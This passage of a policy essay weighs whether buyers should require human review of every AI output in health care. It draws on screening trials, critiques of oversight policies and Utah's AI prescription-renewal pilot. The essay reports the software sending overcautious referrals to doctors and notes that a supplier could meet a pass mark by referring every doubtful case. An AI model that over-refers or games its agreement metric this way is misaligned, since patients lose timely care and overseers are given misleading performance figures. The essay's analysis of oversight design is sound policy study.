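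Purchasing can also delay patients' access to AI, though Denmark's Capital Region bought and installed its system in about three months. Kristina Lång, who leads the MASAI trial, likewise thinks starting is easy because a programme only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Her view is probably too optimistic for hospitals with older systems, and Hovda and colleagues point out that testing and maintaining the software also takes time from radiologists and IT staff, who are already scarce. In England, the proposal to have software do the first grading of eye-screening images dates from 2024, and the UK National Screening Committee was still inviting comments on the evidence in August 2026. That caution may be justified, but it delays any benefit regardless of how fast clinicians review results.

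A hospital can tell these causes of delay apart if its software records when each result is ready, when a clinician opens and signs it, and when the patient is told. The time between opening and signing is the review, and any delay after signing is administrative. The time before opening is mostly a queue, which may come from too few clinicians or from a system that failed to deliver the result. In the hypothetical hospital, the review takes two minutes of a two-month wait.

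The rest of the delay comes from both the rule and the staffing level. The rule requires more staff hours than the hospital has, so either hiring people or relaxing the rule would remove the queue. Participants in the Peterson Institute's workshop expected patients to face the usual delays as long as a clinician had to take part each time. That is likely where clinicians' hours are the bottleneck, but much less likely where patients are waiting for a radiographer or a treatment slot.

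None of these studies isolates the effect of an oversight mandate. The Swedish and Danish programmes introduced software and changed the number of readers at the same time, while PRAIM kept the number of readers the same. The figures show what happens when people read less with a particular product, but give little indication of how a rule by itself would affect waiting times. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same software to comparable clinics with similar staffing, require human approval of every result at half of them, and compare waiting times and missed cases between the two groups.

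A belief that the law requires human review can have the same effect as an actual requirement. Hovda and colleagues treat replacing one of two radiologists as the most radical saving now possible, partly because of European guidelines on double reading and partly because they understand the EU AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. The Act does not require a radiologist to read every mammogram, but a programme that assumes it does will keep paying for those readings without finding out whether they are worth the cost.

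## The argument for compulsory review, premise by premise

A public buyer or insurer that makes a person check every output relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The AI makes errors that matter.
2. A reviewer can recognise them.
3. The reviewer has the time and authority to act on them.
4. Review prevents more harm than its delays cause.
5. No cheaper safeguard does as well.

If one of these premises is false for a particular use, reviewing every case wastes effort or does harm, unless the review serves a purpose other than preventing errors. The argument can therefore succeed for an AI scribe and fail for retinal software in the same hospital.

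### Whether the errors matter, and whether reviewers can recognise them

AI does make errors, but they may be no worse than those patients already face. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a covering clinician often approves an ordinary renewal with limited individual review. Software that asks every patient about side effects could make fewer mistakes than a hurried doctor, even if it makes more than an ideal one.

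The best reply is that one software fault can affect everybody who uses the program, as the Massachusetts essay scores showed, whereas a careless doctor harms only her own patients. This is a good reason to monitor software closely but a weaker reason to check every output, because a fault that affects many cases will usually show up in a sample.

The premise that reviewers can recognise errors is more doubtful. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. All of them depend on people being able to reliably oversee algorithms, and Green found that most research contradicts this assumption. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three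 times as often as they were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants, and so detained more people.

Green thinks the difficulty is built into the task. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

However, many of Green's examples are predictions about what somebody will do. A judge who doubts a risk score cannot look up whether the defendant will reoffend, whereas a clinician can check a draft note against their memory of the consultation. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Reviewers can evidently recognise some errors, probably best when they have information the software lacks. But the review formula shows that even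 a fairly good reviewer can make the results of accurate software worse, so a buyer should test its own reviewers before making their check compulsory.

### Whether general-purpose AI allows both review and productivity

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that for much of the work governments want general-purpose AI to do, proper human review would cancel the benefit of using it. Their paper, which has not yet passed peer review, concerns British policing, but they expect the same problem in other public services.

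Relins and Birks accept that people can oversee narrow tools. Software that produces a risk score does one job with a known error rate, and the official adds what she knows about the case. A general-purpose model writes the analysis that the official would have written. To find its mistakes, she has to know the right analysis already or work it out herself, in which case the software has saved her little. Otherwise, she has not really checked it. They conclude that an organisation can gain the promised productivity only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

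Suppose a hospital doctor takes 40 minutes to read a long record and write a discharge summary. Software can draft the summary in seconds, but she still needs 30 minutes to check the record for anything the draft omits. Careful review therefore reduces the saving from 40 minutes to 10. The hospital will be tempted to let her read only the draft, which may be wrong even if it reads well.

This is a serious problem for summaries of material the reviewer has not read, but less so where checking is much quicker than writing. A teacher, for example, can solve the ten equations on a worksheet faster than she could devise them. The hospital could also have the doctor check one discharge summary in ten against the full record. Review would then take an average of three minutes per summary, and the hospital would keep most of the time saved, but nine patients in ten would get a summary that nobody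 had checked.

Relins and Birks also claim that nobody can measure the accuracy of open-ended outputs. That seems too strong for medical notes, since researchers have counted the statements that scribes invent and omit. They are more convincing about "low-stakes" uses. A routine summary becomes important when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. A school that exempts routine documents from review cannot know which ones will matter later. They recommend that police forces pause the use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific policing tasks.

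### Whether the reviewer can act, and who takes the blame

The doctor who signs 300 results an hour lacks the time to act on an error even if she could recognise it. Hospitals and agencies have a motive to leave her there, because her signature protects them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and the person nearest to an automated system similarly takes the blame for its failures, though she may have had little control over it.

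Green's clearest example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, with the chief citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and his commander faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to buy it. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight let leaders and vendors take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame its operators for its failures. He thinks this would be harmful even if the operators were good at catching errors.

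Contract terms like those in the retinal example can prevent some of this, especially if the hospital and supplier are also held responsible for errors that the reviewer had no fair chance to catch. But these terms make review slower and more expensive, so a buyer who uses them to make the premise about time and authority true also makes it harder to show that review is worth the delay.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing authority promises not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber of an AI renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic. This is fair to clinicians who only lend their names, but because it covers them "solely" as named prescribers, a doctor who examines the case and approves a bad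 renewal may be more exposed than one who never looks. A hospital that copies the idea should also protect reviewers who follow the agreed procedure.

### How a promise of review can excuse a poor tool

Green's other main criticism is that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. People object that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, the agency answers that an official makes the final decision, and the tool stays as it was.

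Green finds this pattern in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. He thinks a judge's oversight gave the court little reason to accept a tool it would otherwise have rejected.

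That conclusion does not hold for every tool. In the earlier hypothetical example, a retinal grader reviewed only the doubtful cases and raised accuracy from 90% with the software alone to 91.7%. A hospital that requires 91% should reject the software on its own and accept it with her review. But Green is right that the hospital needs measurements to make this claim. His criticism also depends on what an agency would do if it could not promise review. Some agencies would drop a doubtful tool, but others would use it unchecked.

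Wilson and colleagues explain why the promise persuades people so easily. Early control engineering had a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a controller and instructions went back to the machine. Deployed decision systems usually have no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing her without expecting her to act. A vendor can therefore use the phrase for someone who receives a report, while the buyer imagines someone who controls the system.

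They call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies advertise their environmental virtues and keep quiet about the damage they do. The law can encourage humanwashing. A proposed EU AI liability directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a person played a role in theirs.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person involved helps to train the system or to make decisions, what effect she has, and what evidence shows it. A buyer could include these questions in a tender. Wilson and colleagues suspect humanwashing wherever the person has no evident effect, but a hospital may never have measured her effect. The term fits better when a vendor has refused to measure that effect.

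### Whether the benefit exceeds the delay

Review delays every patient to protect the few for whom the AI's output is wrong. Suppose reviewing 10,000 prescription renewals stops 20 harmful ones and makes every patient wait two days. If 5% of patients have already run out of tablets, 500 go two days without medicine.

A delayed renewal would hardly matter for hay fever tablets. It matters a great deal for apixaban, a blood thinner on Utah's list, because missed doses can leave a patient unprotected against clots. But a wrong renewal of apixaban can also cause serious bleeding, so one rule for the whole list would suit neither apixaban nor hay fever tablets.

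Supporters of review can reply that delay comes mainly from too few reviewers, as the capacity calculation showed, and that some reviews can happen afterwards. A doctor who finds a mistake in a 90-day prescription renewal the next morning can phone the patient before most of the harm is done, but finding a mistake the morning after an operation would be too late to prevent most of the harm.

The premise about cheaper safeguards is the hardest to defend, because checking a small sample reveals most widespread faults, as it does with exam essays. Defenders of compulsory review can reply that sampling misses most isolated errors, but this supports their case only if reviewers would catch those errors and the harm would be serious.

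### Someone to answer for the decision

Another defence of human review, which does not depend on accuracy, is that a public body that makes a decision about a person owes them someone who answers for the decision, explains it and can change it. Green explains that people want public decisions to follow consistent rules but also to respond to individual circumstances, and that an algorithm cannot adapt to a situation its designers did not foresee. He cites scholars who argue that justice in an individual case requires human judgement when the decision involves ethics and context. Automation also threatens due process when people get no notice of a decision or cannot challenge it effectively.

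This defence, that a person must be answerable, is a poor reason to give a patient a later and less accurate result. Suppose a patient with diabetes goes to a clinic whose software grades 95% of photographs correctly. As in the earlier example, the grader's review would lower that to about 92%, and she would wait two months for it. She would prefer the software's answer today.

The patient can have someone to hold accountable without compulsory review. The clinic can name a consultant who is responsible for choosing and monitoring the software, explain the result to her, and have somebody read her photograph again if she asks. Compensation does not require a reviewer either. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a physician's standard.

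Her preference depends on average results, and the software may do worse for patients like her. If it does, the clinic should tell her. Other patients may prefer to wait for a person, and a clinic with enough graders could let each patient choose. But a rule that makes her wait in order to protect her is hard to justify when she understands the choice and the review makes her result worse.

Suppose instead that software at her insurer recommends refusing an injection. The case for compulsory review is much stronger here, even if the software applies the coverage rules more accurately than a clinician would. The photograph has a correct reading that she and the clinic both want to find, whereas the refusal denies her a treatment she wants and may depend on whether a rule suits her unusual case. She is entitled to raise that with someone who can depart from the recommendation. A right of appeal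 does not fully replace this person, because many patients never appeal.

This defence requires the clinician to give her own reasons for a refusal, not just sign it. Relins and Birks cite research in which language models produced explanations that did not reflect what had determined their answers, so a reviewer who pastes in such an explanation has not explained the refusal. A payment rule could require the clinician to state which coverage condition the patient does not meet and which document shows this, and to give a name and telephone number for questions. Exam marking falls between the cases of the photograph and the refusal, because a pupil wants an accurate mark but also needs a way to argue that an original answer deserved credit.

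### Utah's shrinking review

Utah's pilot starts with review of every case and reduces it as results accumulate. The state waives licensing rules so that the software can authorise renewals, and patients pay $4. The state neither buys the service nor pays for it, but a public buyer could put the same stages in a contract.

The software may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not change a treatment. It covers 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The patient photographs the label or bottle. The software then checks a national prescription database, asks about symptoms and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or refers it to a doctor. One of the company's founders told Fortune (2026) that this almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

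| Phase | Patients | A doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus quarterly analysis of referred cases |

The agreement lists performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce did set pass marks for a second pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The department requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

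In its first five months, Doctronic fell well short of Legion's standard. Its software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, TechTarget reports. The software referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 recommended renewals that doctors disagreed with and 87 referrals they considered overcautious.

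Those figures do not prove that the software is unsafe. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analyses, which used a published risk scale, rated the disagreements as minor to moderate risk at most. Two doctors might also disagree about 9% of renewals, just as two examiners disagree about essays. Utah needs to know how often doctors disagree with each other before it can choose a sensible pass mark. The same update said the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

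The figures also do not prove that the software is safe. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, that the sample was small, and that the state has begun an independent review. Automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate, so the independent reviewers should judge at least some requests without seeing the software's answer.

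The number of cases limits what each phase can establish. Legion's first standard allows four disagreements in 250 requests. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time, and software with a rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. This is a reasonable test of common disagreements, but it includes too few cases to test well for rare harm. If 1,250 patients pass through the first two phases without a serious injury, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 400. Doctronic's founders spoke of tens of thousands of patients in the first year, and at that rate about 50 of every 20,000 would be seriously injured.

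The number of reviews also has to match the risk. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, the average is 1.3 patients per drug, so the first phase may include no one taking a particular blood thinner. Fortune and Becker's Hospital Review both describe 250 reviews for each category of medicine, which would be much safer, but the signed agreement specifies the first 250 patients. A contract should set the number of reviews for each group of drugs, with more for the dangerous ones.

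Two other terms would be worth adding. One would restart full review when the software changes. Nothing in Doctronic's three phases does this, so 1,250 good results from one version could be used to justify relying on a later version that nobody has tested as thoroughly. The other would limit referrals, because a company can otherwise raise its agreement rate and meet the pass mark by referring every doubtful case to a doctor. Referrals could become most of the doctors' work once they no longer review every renewal. For 20,000 patients with one renewal each, the three phases would require about 2,200 to 3,100 reviews, while a 28% referral rate would add 5,600 cases.

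Utah's experience also supports Green's warning that a promise of review can silence criticism. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which recommended suspending the pilot. Officials declined because a physician still reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That addressed the worry about present patients but not the worry about later phases, when the software would act before any doctor looked. The officials promised that the software would have to prove consistently safe before then, and they invited the board to examine the data.

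By October the experiment had grown to pilots by four companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had agreed to take part (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Other alternatives to checking every case

A buyer or insurer could also use random audits, review on request, monitoring by the institution, or payment by outcome. The table lists the main terms each would need.

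| Alternative | What the contract or payment rule must specify | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | A sample from all outputs, auditors who do not see the AI's answer, and the result that triggers an investigation | Isolated errors stay in place, or nobody follows up the ones that auditors find |
| Review on request | Clear notice, no fee, a deadline, and a new reviewer with power to change the result | People who do not know that the result is wrong never ask |
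| Monitoring by the institution | Evidence before adoption, regular data from the supplier, and a named official who can stop the system | The institution wants the project to succeed and depends on the supplier's figures |
| Payment by outcome | An outcome that the insurer can measure and attribute to the service, and deductions for rare harms | The supplier selects easy patients or neglects harms that do not affect its pay |

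An audit is more useful when somebody can still correct the error. Auditors who read a sample of renewals within a day can protect the patients in that sample as well as detect a pattern, but those who read surgical approvals a month later can only protect future patients. The contract should therefore base the time limit for audits on how quickly an error does harm. Utah's final phase could miss smaller faults, because a 5% check has only a 64% chance of including any of 20 faulty renewals, by the same sampling arithmetic used for exam essays.

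Review on request costs little because few people use it, but that low use is also its weakness. Green objects that it puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. Utah partly avoids this by giving pharmacists the right to refer a renewal to a doctor. Pharmacists can see from the prescription that it came from an AI system, and they know more about drug interactions than most patients do. A retinal programme could give the same right to the nurse who takes the photographs. However, the number of requests is a poor measure of quality, since patients who ask for few reviews may be satisfied or may never have noticed the option.

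Monitoring by the institution is closest to what Green proposes. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and could use it only after public review and approval. This might have brought Utah's medical board into the discussion before the agreement took effect. The process would be slow for a hospital that buys dozens of minor tools, and public reviewers can miss technical faults. A health service could reserve the full procedure for tools that affect treatment or payment.

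After approval, the official in charge needs data and the power to act. Utah's AI office receives monthly reports of approvals, refusals, complaints and known injuries, and can end Doctronic's agreement at any time for any reason. Most hospitals have less power than that over a supplier. But the company writes the reports, and it can report only the injuries it hears about. A public insurer could compare the reports with its own records of hospital admissions.

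Payment by outcome lets the supplier decide how much human review to pay for. In the ACCESS example, that could lead a company to drop a check that prevents rare harm. Similarly, if an insurer paid a company $4 for every patient whose medicine continued without a gap, the company would earn more by approving doubtful renewal requests.

The insurer could deduct money for each unsafe renewal that an independent audit found. If the audit sampled 5% of renewals, the company would expect to lose one-twentieth of the deduction for each unsafe approval, so the deduction would have to exceed $80 to outweigh the $4 fee. If auditors recognised only half of the unsafe renewals they read, the deduction would have to exceed $160. The insurer would therefore still need people who can recognise the software's errors, but they would read only one renewal in twenty.
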